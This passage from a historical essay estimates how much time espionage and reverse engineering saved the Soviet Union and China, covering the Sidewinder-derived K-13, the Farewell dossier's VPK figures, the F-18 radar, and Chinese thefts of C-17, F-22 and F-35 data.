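Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the Sidewinder, instead credits the spy Stig Wennerström. As Swedish air attaché in Washington, Wennerström helped negotiate Sweden's purchase of the missile and passed information about it to the Soviets. Westrum says the Soviets had the plans and copied them so closely that they duplicated the part numbers. The known Soviet accounts do not mention Wennerström, but the people who wrote them might not have been told about him. Soviet engineers also had to develop their own seeker and rocket fuel,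 which is stronger evidence against Westrum's claim. Wennerström's information may have filled gaps, but the Chinese specimens were probably the main source.

### How the Sidewinder works

A mirror behind the missile's glass nose focuses infrared radiation onto a cell of lead sulfide, whose electrical resistance changes when the radiation hits it. The mirror is part of a spinning gyroscope, which keeps pointing in the same direction while the missile turns around it. When the target drifts off center, the electronics push the gyroscope back toward the target. The strength of that push shows how fast the target's direction is changing, which is the only measurement the missile needs to steer.

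Two objects on a collision course see each other at a constant bearing. The Sidewinder therefore turns whenever the bearing changes, a method called proportional navigation:

missile's turning rate = *N* × rate at which the target's direction changes

Here *N* is a fixed number, typically between three and five. If *N* is 4 and the target's direction is shifting by 2 degrees per second, the missile turns at 8 degrees per second until the shift stops. The missile doesn't need to measure the target's distance or speed.

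Most guided missiles of the time also needed an autopilot, because a fin set at a given angle turns a missile much more sharply in dense air than in thin air. In the Sidewinder, the seeker's signal controls how hard the fins push instead of their angle. Dense or fast-moving air pushes back harder, so the fins move less, which makes the correction without an autopilot.

The missile also must not roll too quickly, or the fins will push in the wrong direction by the time they respond. To limit the roll without wiring, a sensor or a motor, each tail wing has a rolleron, a hinged tab holding a small notched wheel. The passing air spins the wheel at 40,000 to 60,000 revolutions per minute, so it acts as a gyroscope. If the missile starts to roll, the spinning wheel tilts and swings the tab into the airflow, which slows the roll.

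The Soviet copy has five sections: the seeker, the steering unit, the warhead, the proximity fuse, and the rocket motor. This layout let different institutes work on different sections at once and made substitutions easier than in the Tu-4. The Soviet government did not insist on an exact copy this time, and OKB-134 used a different motor and a heavier warhead.

Gennady Sokolovsky, later chief engineer of the Soviet missile bureau Vympel, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". According to *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (2020), Soviet designers had been building heavy, complex and expensive missiles because they treated missiles as unmanned aircraft to be steered from outside. Another Soviet bureau was already developing a heat-seeking missile, however, so this account overstates the designers' ignorance. They were impressed by how little equipment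 the Americans had needed. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) notes that the seeker's gyroscope was much smaller than its Soviet counterparts.

Engineers could learn most of this by taking a specimen apart. A rolleron's purpose is fairly clear to anyone who spins the wheel and tilts it. The composition of the fuel and the sensitivity of the lead sulfide cell gave the Soviets the most trouble. Both depended on manufacturing methods that the wreckage did not reveal.

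### From wreckage to service

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| November 28, 1958 | The Soviet government orders a copy |
| March 1959 | A modified MiG-19 fires the first missiles, without working guidance |
| October 21, 1959 | First guided firing, at a target descending by parachute |
| December 8, 1959 | A K-13 shoots down a pilotless MiG-15 |
| February 2, 1960 | The government orders mass production |
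| 1960 | The K-13 enters limited service |
| July 9, 1961 | The missile appears in public at a Moscow air show |
| March 2, 1962 | The air force accepts the improved version, the R-3S |

The first firings took place within about four months of the order, but they tested little more than the airframe and motor. Soviet industry could not make the American fuel, so the K-13 used a weaker substitute. Two institutes designed competing seekers based on the American one, but only one design worked. During a series of early launches, the self-destruct mechanism failed and five shots at ground targets were unsatisfactory.

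In 1959, opponents tried to stop the project, arguing that the Sidewinder had performed poorly over China. Supporters replied that Taiwan's pilots had been inexperienced, and the work continued.

The K-13 also fell short of its intended range. The gas generator that powered its controls ran for only 11 seconds, so the designers developed one that lasted at least 21. This change was the main reason for the R-3S, which could reach a target 7.6 kilometers away at high altitude. While this work was under way, in October 1960, the air force accepted the MiG-21F-13, the fighter meant to carry the missile.

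The Soviet Union therefore took about two years to get a copy into limited service, the figure that popular accounts usually give. It took a little over three years to reach the R-3S, the first version to be widely produced, which better fits the definition of a fielded weapon.

Other countries struggled to make the Soviet copy even with full documentation. Czechoslovakia signed a licensing agreement in 1960, and all its missiles missed in the first tests. Its planners estimated that making 4,000 a year would require more than 4,100 workers. China received the Soviet documents and sample missiles in 1961 but did not complete tests of its version, the PL-2, until 1967, about nine years after it recovered the American originals. China's quarrel with Moscow and its domestic turmoil may explain part of the delay. But the Soviets needed only about a third as long with the same specimens, because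 they already had missile designers and seeker laboratories.

### How much time the copy saved

William McLean's team at a US Navy test station in the California desert began work on the Sidewinder in the late 1940s. Strasam dates the missile's first live firing to September 1952, its first interception to September 1953 and its entry into Navy service to mid-1956. Strasam is a weak source, but Smithsonian Magazine also gives 1956 as the year the missile entered service.

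| Stage | Sidewinder | K-13 and R-3S |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work to first firing | Several years | About 4 months |
| First firing to first target shot down | About 12 months | About 9 months |
| First target shot down to full service | About 33 months | About 27 months |

The Soviets gained most of their advantage before the first firing. McLean's team had spent the years before its own first firing finding a design that worked, while the Soviets got one immediately from the specimens. Testing and production then took the Soviets only nine months less than they had taken the Americans.

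The time saved, however, depends on what the Soviets would otherwise have built. They already had one air-to-air missile in service, the K-5. It followed a radar beam that the pilot had to keep on the target until impact, whereas a pilot could fire a Sidewinder and turn away. They were also developing the K-8, a much larger missile for interceptors, with radar-guided and heat-seeking versions. Work on it had begun in 1955, and it entered service around 1960.

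The Soviet Union would thus have had a heat-seeking missile at about the same time without the Sidewinder, but not one light enough for a small fighter such as the MiG-21. A later version of the K-8 weighed 292 kilograms, nearly four times as much as the R-3S. The table below estimates when an original light missile might have been ready if work had started in November 1958, and compares that date with March 1962, when the R-3S was accepted.

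| Assumed pace | Missile in service | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the K-8, about five years | Late 1963 | Nearly 2 |
| As fast as the K-5, about six years | Late 1964 | Nearly 3 |

Espionage may have saved less time, because OKB-134 already had experimental missiles of its own, but these were larger, more complex and far less reliable than the Sidewinder. The bureau responsible for the K-8 was too busy to take on the copy, so it would probably have had no time for a new light missile either. The saving grows by a year or more if it is measured to the K-13's limited service in 1960. About two years seems the most reasonable estimate, with a plausible range of one to four.

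A missile the Soviets designed themselves might also have arrived on time but worked badly. The US Air Force's own missile, the Falcon, entered service a few months before the Navy's Sidewinder, but Smithsonian Magazine describes it as so finicky that it became synonymous with failure in Vietnam. The Soviets copied the better of the two American designs, a benefit that an estimate of years saved does not measure.

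### Falling behind again

The R-3S entered service in 1962, six years after the original. Its main weakness, which it shared with the original, was that it could attack only from behind, where the seeker could detect the hot exhaust. Rain and clouds absorbed the infrared radiation, and the sun could draw the missile away. Missilery.info credits the R-3S with shooting down 16 American aircraft in 46 launches over Vietnam in 1966, a success rate of 35 percent. Of the 10 victories it lists for Indian MiG-21s in the 1971 war with Pakistan, two came from the missile and eight from guns.

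The American and Soviet versions began to diverge in the early 1960s, when both countries developed a radar-guided model. Motorola fitted a radar seeker into the space that had held the heat seeker. Soviet designers, who had no American example to copy, produced a longer missile that weighed 93 kilograms instead of 75. It did not enter service until 1967, partly because the fighter radar it depended on was late.

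The Soviets turned to American hardware again for their next heat-seeking version. By 1967 the US Navy had the AIM-9D, whose cooled detector could pick up fainter targets. The Soviets examined examples captured in the Vietnam War and began work on a similar missile on November 28, 1967. The air force accepted it as the R-13M on January 3, 1974. The work had taken more than six years, almost twice as long as for the R-3S, though the R-13M also gained a new fuse, a stronger motor and a seeker that could look further to the side. Some of its features resembled those of later Sidewinders, so Soviet engineers may have obtained those missiles as well.

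Spies also stole a Sidewinder from a West German air base in October 1967 and later sent it to Moscow in pieces by air freight. Soviet work on the R-13M began only weeks after the theft, but the two may have had little to do with each other. A West German spokesman thought the Soviets already knew the missile, and Pentagon officials told The New York Times that intact Sidewinders had presumably fallen into enemy hands in Vietnam. One senior officer thought the theft did matter, because the stolen missile was in perfect condition and those from Vietnam were probably damaged. The Soviets could use an undamaged seeker to learn how sensitive it was, which would help them design flares or other decoys even if they learned nothing new about building missiles.

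The Soviets sometimes made progress without a specimen to copy. In the 1970s they fielded the R-60, a smaller heat-seeking missile of their own design. But no version of the K-13 could reliably attack from every direction, something the American AIM-9L could do by the late 1970s.

The success of the K-13 so impressed Andrei Lyapin, the head of Vympel, that he also supported a more doubtful project, the K-25, a copy of the larger, radar-guided American Sparrow missile. The Soviet Union already had a comparable missile, the K-23, whose seeker was harder to jam. According to *Rocket K-25 ("product 370")*, the Americans were already completing a more advanced Sparrow, so by copying the older one Soviet specialists "deliberately doomed themselves to lag".

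## The Soviet Union's own figures for time saved by stolen technology

Historians and veterans made most of the estimates for the atomic bomb, the Tu-4 and the Sidewinder, often decades later. By the 1970s, Soviet defense ministries were estimating each year how much money and research time Western technology had saved them, and a KGB officer passed many of these records to France.

### The shopping lists

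The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, ran the system. It brought together the heads of the main defense ministries and oversaw the development of every Soviet weapon. When designers in 12 industries asked for Western equipment or documents, the VPK turned their requests into a list of "requirements". Each entry described the item and gave its maximum price and the agency assigned to get it. Some also named the company or person who had it.

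In one entry from the late 1970s, the VPK offered 170,000 rubles for samples and documents on the memory of a cruise missile's computer. Its priority code, A-I, meant that the item might solve a problem in a future weapon. An American machine for testing memory chips, for which the VPK would pay up to 4.5 million rubles, was coded B-I, meaning that it was expected to substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons.

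The KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and their East European partners did most of the collecting. Trade officials and scientists also took part, often openly. About 90 percent of the 100,000 or so documents they acquired each year were unclassified, so the Soviet figures cover more than theft. But about 70 percent of the items the Soviets judged most significant were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise under government control.

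The VPK combined the ministries' estimates of their savings into a yearly report for the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and sent copies to the agencies that had done the collecting.

### Farewell

Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer, evaluated stolen material for the KGB's science and technology branch. Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* says that Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell, offered his services to French intelligence for ideological reasons and supplied 4,000 KGB documents. They covered the program's goals, its successes and the items still sought. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981, and Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, soon read the files. In 1982, Moscow police arrested Vetrov for killing a man, which ended his spying. Investigators later discovered his espionage, and the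 Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

In September 1985 the Pentagon released many of the program's figures in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985). Gates sent this paper to outside readers and hinted that his own CIA analysts had written it. Weisskopf (1985) reported in the Washington Post, in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S*, that it drew on Kremlin documents from a KGB agent working for the French. The Pentagon paper summarizes the Soviet records without reproducing them, so readers could not check how the ministries had calculated their savings.

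### What the accounts contained

| Soviet five-year plan, 1976–80 | Figure in the 1985 paper |
|---|---|
| Requirements fully met | More than 3,500 |
| Equipment acquired | More than 30,000 pieces, about half of them used to improve weapons |
| Technical documents acquired | More than 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Research costs saved | About 1.4 billion rubles |

The paper puts the time saved at two years at most on advanced research projects and five at most on earlier ones, but it gives no average. In one of its examples, documents cut two years from research on fuses for a new generation of munitions.

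More than 5,000 Soviet projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s, mostly in ways other than saving time. It raised the technical level of the work in several thousand projects and shortened or eliminated stages of research in somewhat more than a thousand. Shorter research is last in the paper's ranking of four benefits, after redirecting existing projects, starting new ones and raising technical standards.

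The VPK's budget also suggests that the Soviet government wanted more than cheaper research. The VPK reserved about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, which the paper converts to $1.4 billion, but the recorded savings for 1980 were only about 400 million rubles, equivalent to $640 million of research. The comparison is rough because the collectors met only about a third of the requirements each year and may not have spent the whole fund, and because the savings covered only some of the acquisitions.

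The ministries recorded each saving in the year they acquired the technology. Most of the 1980 savings were for weapons planned for the late 1980s and early 1990s, so they were predictions that no one could check against a finished weapon for years.

### The F-18 radar

The paper's most striking example is the American F-18 fighter's fire-control radar, which finds targets and helps aim weapons at them. Soviet engineers wanted a radar that could pick out an aircraft flying below the fighter, where ground echoes can hide it.

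A pulse-Doppler radar solves this problem by measuring speed. An echo from an approaching object returns at a higher frequency than the radar sent out:

increase in frequency = 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength

If a fighter flies at 250 meters per second and its radar uses a wavelength of 3 centimeters, echoes from the ground ahead return at frequencies up to about 17,000 hertz higher than the transmitted signal. An aircraft approaching head-on at the same speed doubles the closing speed, so its echo returns about 33,000 hertz higher, and the radar can separate the two by frequency. A digital processor can do this quickly using a calculation method called the fast Fourier transform.

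The Soviets estimated that documents on the F-18 saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million rubles. The paper calls this one of the most successful uses ever made of Western technology. According to the paper, the documents became the technical basis for the radars of the latest Soviet fighters. Soviet engineers had adopted American component designs, fast Fourier transform algorithms, terrain mapping and techniques for improving the radar's resolution.

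Elsewhere the paper says that William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who spied for Poland from 1978 to 1981, advanced Soviet technology by "about five years". Hughes made the F-18's radar, so this could be the same saving as the one reported for that radar.

### Which Soviet radar gained five years?

The history of Soviet fighter radars in Microwave Journal makes it hard to find one that fits the claim.

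| Radar | Fighter | Development | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaslon | MiG-31 | First tests in 1973 | In service in December 1981 |
| N019 | MiG-29 | Stopgap design of the late 1970s | In service by the mid-1980s |
| N001 | Su-27 | Stopgap design of the late 1970s | Failed state trials in 1982, passed in 1991 |
| N010 Zhuk | MiG-29M | First tests in 1986 | Never in Russian service |

The Zaslon radar was being tested five years before the F-18 first flew. It also steered its beam electronically, while the F-18's radar moved its antenna mechanically.

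The N019 and N001 radars came from a program that began in 1974. The Soviets wanted two digital radars that could track several targets at once, but both design institutes fell behind and had to produce simpler models that were still partly analog and could prepare an attack on only one target at a time. The terrain mapping that the 1985 paper mentions appeared only in later versions. Engineers might have used some of the F-18 material in the simpler models, but a five-year gain is difficult to see in the N001. The Soviets accepted it 17 years after the program began, mainly because the Su-27 would otherwise have had no radar.

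The N019 also did not match the American radar. Johann Koeck commanded a squadron of former East German MiG-29s after German reunification. The Aviationist's *Here's why the MiG-29 could defeat the best western fighters* (2015) reports that he considered the radar at least a generation behind the F-18's. He found it unreliable and poor at detecting and attacking aircraft below it. Microwave Journal, however, rates its performance against low-flying targets as good, with range falling by only 20 percent. Koeck's account has the advantage of drawing on daily use of the radar, though his aircraft were export models.

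The N010 Zhuk is the best match. *Phazotron Zhuk AE/ASE* (Kopp, 2008) describes it as modeled on the radars of the American F-18 and F-16 fighters. If the F-18 documents saved five years on the Zhuk, its first test, in 1986, would otherwise have come in 1991. But Moscow canceled the MiG-29M, and the Zhuk never entered Russian service, although China later fitted a version to some of its fighters. The documents could therefore have saved as much research time as the Soviets estimated without bringing a Soviet radar into service any sooner.

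Soviet designers also used documents on the F-18 and F-14 to set specifications for equipment that would interfere with those aircraft's radars. This use did not require copying the radar, and the paper does not estimate how much time it saved.

### Faster research, same delivery date

Although research went faster, the basic time for fielding Soviet weapons stayed "about the same", according to the 1985 paper. A secret American estimate from 1983, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), helps explain why. A major new Soviet weapon took nine to 12 years from approval to first service. To keep to strict schedules, officials froze most of its critical technologies when development began. Research finished after that generally had to wait for the next model, and new or modernized weapons appeared only every five to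 10 years.

Suppose a design bureau freezes one fighter design in year 2 and the next in year 10, and each fighter enters service 10 years after its freeze. Suppose also that stolen documents cut 5 years from research on a new radar.

| Radar research ends without theft | Radar research ends with theft | Radar in service without theft | Radar in service with theft | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
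| Year 9 | Year 4 | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |
| Year 6 | Year 1 | Year 20 | Year 12 | 8 |

Saving five years of research can therefore gain eight years or nothing, depending on whether the radar is ready for an earlier design freeze. If freezes come every eight years and research is equally likely to end at any point between them, the theft would gain eight years in five cases out of eight and nothing in the rest. The average gain would be five years, but that would not predict the gain for any particular fighter.

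In both cases a fighter still takes 10 years to develop, but the better radar can appear in an earlier model. This may reconcile the 1985 paper with the 1983 estimate that Western technology gave the Soviets more capable systems "at an earlier date".

The example assumes that everything after the freeze goes to plan, but Soviet industry often could not keep to plan. According to the 1985 paper, the main Soviet weakness was in turning advanced devices into military equipment that factories could make in quantity, not in research. The National Intelligence Council reported production problems with the MiG-31, the T-72 tank and other weapons. Faster research did not save time when production determined the completion date.

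Soviet designers also generally gave each fighter its own radar and missiles, which they developed as a single system. A radar that was ready early might therefore have to wait for the missile or the aircraft.

### How far to trust the figures

Like Soviet managers, the KGB and GRU had an interest in large savings, because they could use the results to defend their budgets. The paper's judgment that the totals were nevertheless conservative applies to rubles, not to the estimates of years saved. A project manager who predicted a five-year gain in 1980 might have moved to another job before anyone could test the prediction.

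The Pentagon was using the paper to argue for stricter export controls, so it had reason to feature the F-18 case, which the paper itself described as exceptional. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), a former White House intelligence official recalls that the FBI thought the losses were overstated. Some of the Pentagon's own technology experts feared that new restrictions would slow American research. The admission that fielding times had barely changed deserves more trust than the headline savings because it weakened the Pentagon's case.

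American claims about microelectronics give another reason for caution. The paper credits smuggled and legally purchased factory equipment with helping to cut the Western lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. But Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The two estimates may not cover the same products, but Sagdeev's is hard to reconcile with the gain the Pentagon described.

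Sabotage might also have distorted later Soviet figures. In January 1982 Weiss proposed using Vetrov's lists to supply the KGB with products that would look genuine but fail later. By his account, the CIA went ahead, and altered chips reached Soviet military equipment while defective plans disrupted chemical plants. Weiss was praising his own idea. The operation came too late to affect the figures for 1976–80, but ministries that recorded savings on acquisition could later have counted a sabotaged design as years gained.

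## Chinese fighters and stolen American design data

From the 2000s onward, hackers in China copied large amounts of data on American military aircraft while Chinese engineers were developing the J-20 stealth fighter and the Y-20 heavy transport. Court papers and leaked documents describe some of these thefts in detail. Estimates of how much the files helped are mostly inference, because nobody inside the Chinese program is known to have revealed how engineers used them, as Vetrov did for the Soviet program.

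### The F-35 intrusions

In April 2009, American newspapers reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter, from its contractors' computers. According to Sandboxx's *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China*, the hackers encrypted the data as they took it, so Pentagon officials had trouble working out what was stolen. The contractors stored data about some of the most secret systems on computers isolated from wider networks.

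The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, gave a larger figure of about 50 terabytes for Chinese thefts of military data. The figure comes from a slide that Edward Snowden leaked and Der Spiegel published in January 2015. The total covered much more than the F-35, including other weapons, officers' personnel records and passwords. Another leaked slide listed radar designs and engine schematics among the losses.

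Neither figure measures how useful the data was. A few pages on making a radar-absorbing coating could help an engineer more than a terabyte of parts lists. American officials differed in how openly they blamed China. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed about two dozen major weapons systems whose designs intruders had accessed, but it did not accuse Beijing of stealing them.

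### Su Bin and the C-17, F-22 and F-35 files

The best evidence about particular files comes from the prosecution of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who dealt in aviation equipment and lived partly in Canada. Canadian police arrested him in 2014, and he pleaded guilty in California in 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he worked with two partners in China from October 2008 until spring 2014. Prosecutors later identified the partners as hackers from the Chinese air force.

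One partner broke into company computers and sent Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the useful ones, and the partner stole them. In January 2010 Su went through a 1,467-page list and highlighted 146 files and folders, all about the C-17, Boeing's heavy military transport. Su also translated documents into Chinese and showed some of the C-17 files to experts in China. The three men wrote reports on the stolen data for the Chinese General Staff's Second Department, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems*.

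Su's expertise made the hacking much more productive because his partner could get into a network but did not know which files an aircraft designer would want. China therefore needed some ability to understand aircraft designs even to choose what to steal.

Su's partner claimed that they had taken 85,000 files on the C-17, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Business Insider cites about 630,000. Some of the servers the hackers reached held the detailed files needed to make the aircraft's parts, but the plea agreement does not specify how many of those files they copied.

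To value the theft, an Air Force colonel estimated the cost of producing seven of the stolen C-17 manuals at $1,875,020. A defense expert who had not seen the manuals estimated $742,177.50. At the colonel's rate of $200 an hour, the higher figure represents about 9,400 hours, or less than five years of work for one engineer. China would have saved that labor only if it had needed to write the same manuals.

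The evidence on the fighters was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Register's *FBI* (2014) reported that the original criminal complaint mentioned 32 American projects and about 220 megabytes of data on the F-22. The F-22 item prosecutors later described in detail was a training presentation of more than 140 pages on a missile launcher. The F-22 carries its missiles inside its body, where they do not reflect radar, and the launcher pushes them out before they fire. An engineer who had worked on the launcher testified that someone could reverse-engineer much of it from the presentation.

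The F-35 item was a flight test plan that set out how many aircraft Lockheed Martin would build for testing, what instruments they would carry and which tests they would fly. The company's engineers had spent 59,959 hours on it, equivalent to 30 engineers working for a year. In May 2012 Su sent his partner a copy partly translated into Chinese. Such a plan could keep a Chinese team from overlooking a test or building too few test aircraft, but the team would still have to fly the tests.

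Su's own claims were far grander. In a 2011 e-mail quoted by CNN (2019), his group said the material would let China "rapidly catch up with US levels" and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". Another report, about a secret American program that the court papers call only Project A, said the stolen information had "extremely vital significance in our country's speeding up the development" of it. These statements show what the thieves hoped for, but they are poor evidence of whether it happened, because Su wanted to sell the data and the Project A report asked for support to collect more.

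### How far the Chinese aircraft trailed

The J-20 is the closest Chinese counterpart to the F-22. According to Janes, a defense publisher, development of the J-20 began in the late 1990s, the design was final in 2008, and the aircraft entered service in 2017. China's smaller J-35 grew out of the J-31, a twin-engine stealth fighter that first flew in 2012 and looks much like the F-35.

| American aircraft | First flight | In service | Chinese aircraft | First flight | In service | Lag in service |
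|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 | 1991 | 1995 | Y-20 | 2013 | 2016 | 21 years |
| F-22 | 1997 | 2005 | J-20 | 2011 | 2017 | 12 years |
| F-35 | 2006 | 2015 | J-35 | 2012, as the J-31 | 2025 at the earliest | At least 10 years |

The time saved by theft depends on when China would have fielded each aircraft without the American data, so these lags do not measure it. The lags also do not account for possible differences in capability between the aircraft in each pair. The first J-20s were less advanced than the F-22 in some respects, especially their engines, but they were designed later and could use newer electronics.

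### Did stolen data shape the J-20?

The order of events rules out one popular version of the story, in which Su Bin's files gave China the design of the J-20.

| Date | J-20 | Thefts and other leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Development begins | Serbia shoots down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999 |
| About 2001 | | Hackers allegedly take stealth files from a Navy research site at China Lake, California |
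| 2008 | Chengdu, the manufacturer, finalizes the design | Su's group begins work in October |
| April 2009 | | Newspapers report the F-35 intrusions |
| April 2010 | | Su receives images of the F-22 launcher presentation |
| January 2011 | First flight | |
| May 2012 | | Su sends his partner the F-35 test plan |
| 2017 | Entry into service | |

Su received the launcher images only nine months before the J-20 flew. The images could have helped engineers improve its weapons bays during the next six years of testing, but they came too late to influence its basic shape. The F-35 intrusions are harder to rule out as an influence, since hackers may have had access for some time before newspapers reported it.

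Earlier leaks fit the J-20's schedule better. James Lewis discussed two of them in *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, a commentary he wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS just after the aircraft appeared in 2011. He thought Serbia had probably shared the F-117's wreckage with China, which denied receiving any, and that the wreckage and the China Lake files together could have given a stealth program "a significant boost". But he called this a hypothesis and said there was not enough data to judge whether it was true.

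Lewis argued partly from the fact that aviation experts had not expected China to develop such an advanced aircraft so quickly. Theft could explain their surprise, but so could poor forecasting, as with General Groves's prediction about the Soviet bomb. China had also learned a great deal openly. When McDonnell Douglas assembled airliners in Shanghai in the early 1990s, Chinese staff photographed and measured the equipment while the plant was empty, and workers took the skills they had learned there to Chinese companies, including tacit knowledge that hackers could not have downloaded.

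Others infer theft from how the aircraft look. Senator Joe Manchin told a hearing that the J-20 was "pretty much mirroring our F-22" and that the J-31 mirrored the F-35, according to *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016). But the J-20 is longer than the F-22 and has small forward wings that the F-22 lacks, and the J-31 has two engines to the F-35's one. Designers working separately also tend to arrive at similar shapes, because any stealth fighter needs internal space for weapons and slanted surfaces that reflect radar away from its source.

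Copying the outline would not have been enough in any case. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

detection range is proportional to (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

If rough joints or a poor coating make a copied fighter reflect radar 16 times as strongly as the original, a given radar will detect the copy at twice the distance. Photographs show a fighter's shape, but the quality of the joints and coatings depends on the factory that builds the copy.

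Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, provided better evidence when he acknowledged that the Chinese had stolen information from American contractors and that it had "helped them develop systems". Unlike Lewis or Manchin's audience, he had access to the Pentagon's secret assessments, but he did not name a system or say how much time China had gained. It seems likely that stolen data helped with some parts of the J-20, but the public evidence does not show which ones.

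### Why having the engine was not enough

China's experience with Russian fighters shows that having a design can do little to help a country build the hardest component, the engine. Russia delivered its first Su-27 fighters to China in 1992 and later licensed a Chinese factory to assemble them. Chinese engineers developed their own version, the J-11B, through this joint production and reverse engineering. In *Buy, Build, or Steal*, Saunders and Wiseman (2011) of the US National Defense University found that the J-11B still relied on imported Russian engines almost two decades after the first deliveries. They reported the same reliance for the J-10, a smaller fighter that China had developed with Israeli help.

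The carrier-based J-15 followed a similar path. Around 2001 China bought an unfinished prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, from Ukraine. The J-15 flew in 2009 and first landed on a Chinese aircraft carrier in 2012. Russia also supplied its engines, so they did not delay its entry into service. Copying the aircraft faster would have helped little, since China had no carrier in service until September 2012.

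Chinese engineers could take the Russian engine apart, so they did not lack drawings or measurements. Much of the difficulty was in the turbine. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the engine's size. In modern fighter engines, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating insulates their surface.

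The blades also spin so fast that the hot metal slowly stretches, a process called creep. In ordinary metal, creep and cracks tend to start at the boundaries between crystals, so manufacturers grow each advanced blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy.

Measuring such a blade's shape, X-raying its channels and analyzing its alloy are the easier parts of copying it. The factory then has to cast it by pouring molten metal around a ceramic core and withdrawing the mold from the furnace slowly enough for one crystal to form. Engineers can't learn the right furnace temperatures or withdrawal speed from a finished blade, or how to stop the core from shifting, so they have to find these by trial and error. They also have to reduce the number of bad castings until the factory can make thousands of good blades at a reasonable cost.

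After that, engineers have to run complete engines for hundreds or thousands of hours, because some faults appear only after long use. Each time they correct a serious fault, they may have to repeat much of the test. More staff can run more engines at once, but they can't make a single engine accumulate hours faster.

Small manufacturing errors can greatly shorten an engine's life. A common rule of thumb is that a blade's life halves for roughly every 15 degrees Celsius that its metal runs hotter:

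life of copied blade = life of original × (1/2)^(extra temperature ÷ 15)

If slightly misplaced cooling channels leave a blade 45 degrees too hot, it lasts an eighth as long. A blade designed for 2,000 hours would wear out in 250.

Stolen engine schematics like those on the NSA's slide mostly provide measurements that a thief could also take from a specimen engine. They are more useful when the thief has no specimen, as with the F-22 and F-35 engines. Records of how a factory solved its casting problems would be more useful still. Boeing's C-17 files probably contained little of this information, because Pratt & Whitney made that aircraft's engines.

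### Russian engines as a shortcut

In the 1980s, Chinese engineers began work on the WS-10, an engine in the same class as the Su-27's. Some J-11Bs flew with it by about 2010. The single-engine J-10 kept its Russian engines until around the end of the 2010s, probably in part because an engine failure would usually mean losing the aircraft.

The J-20 also entered service with Russian engines. It switched to the WS-10 in 2021, according to The National Interest's *China Might Have 250 J-20 Stealth Fighters*. Its intended engine is the more powerful WS-15, and a J-20 first flew with two of them on June 29, 2023. By then, outside observers had been following reports of the WS-15's development for about 15 years, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023).

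Buying Russian engines therefore meant that the J-20 could enter service without waiting for a Chinese engine. The table shows when the fighter could have entered service if China had insisted on waiting for one.

| Engine | J-20 in service | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Russian AL-31, as happened | 2017 | None |
| WS-10 | About 2021 | About 4 years |
| WS-15 | After mid-2023 | More than 6 years |

By this reckoning, buying Russian engines saved China about four years. That estimate could be too high, because without them the Chinese air force might have accepted an early WS-10 that wore out quickly or put more money into finishing it. But the estimate is firmer than any available for the stolen data, because the table uses actual dates for the J-20 and its engines, and everyone agrees that the Russian engines went into the aircraft.

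Importing a finished weapon also takes time. Saunders and Wiseman note that a unit with newly purchased fighters usually becomes operational four or five years after the deal is signed, even though such sales often include pilot training, spare parts and help with maintenance.

### China's position in 2025 and 2026

Several assessments of Chinese fighters are now out of date. In 2011 Saunders and Wiseman thought China's military aircraft industry was 15 to 20 years behind. Sirrs, in *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, later compared China's stealth fighters with failed projects in Argentina, Egypt and India, and expected engines, weapons and sensors to hold the Chinese fighters back. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that China was struggling to bring its fighters up to American standards and that imitation no longer saved time or money.

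China had built only about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019 and was making about 20 a year. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026 by the British defense institute RUSI, calls those early aircraft relatively immature. By late 2025 China was making about 120 a year, in improved versions that RUSI considers technologically mature. RUSI expects around 1,000 J-20s to be in service by 2030.

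The current number of J-20s is uncertain. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites the specialist Andreas Rupprecht's estimate of about 500 deliveries by the middle of 2026. Rupprecht had identified the 300th aircraft from its serial number the previous September. Going from 300 to 500 in nine or ten months would require about 250 a year, roughly twice RUSI's rate. At 120 a year, the total would have reached about 400. The factory had probably already built more than 300 when that aircraft was photographed, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, China has at least twice as many J-20s as the United States has F-22s. The American fleet has 185 aircraft, 143 of them assigned to combat units, and production ended in 2011.

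Production grew after the J-20 stopped depending on Russian engines. New assembly lines and a settled design must also have helped, but the factory could hardly have built 120 twin-engine fighters a year without a steady domestic supply of engines.

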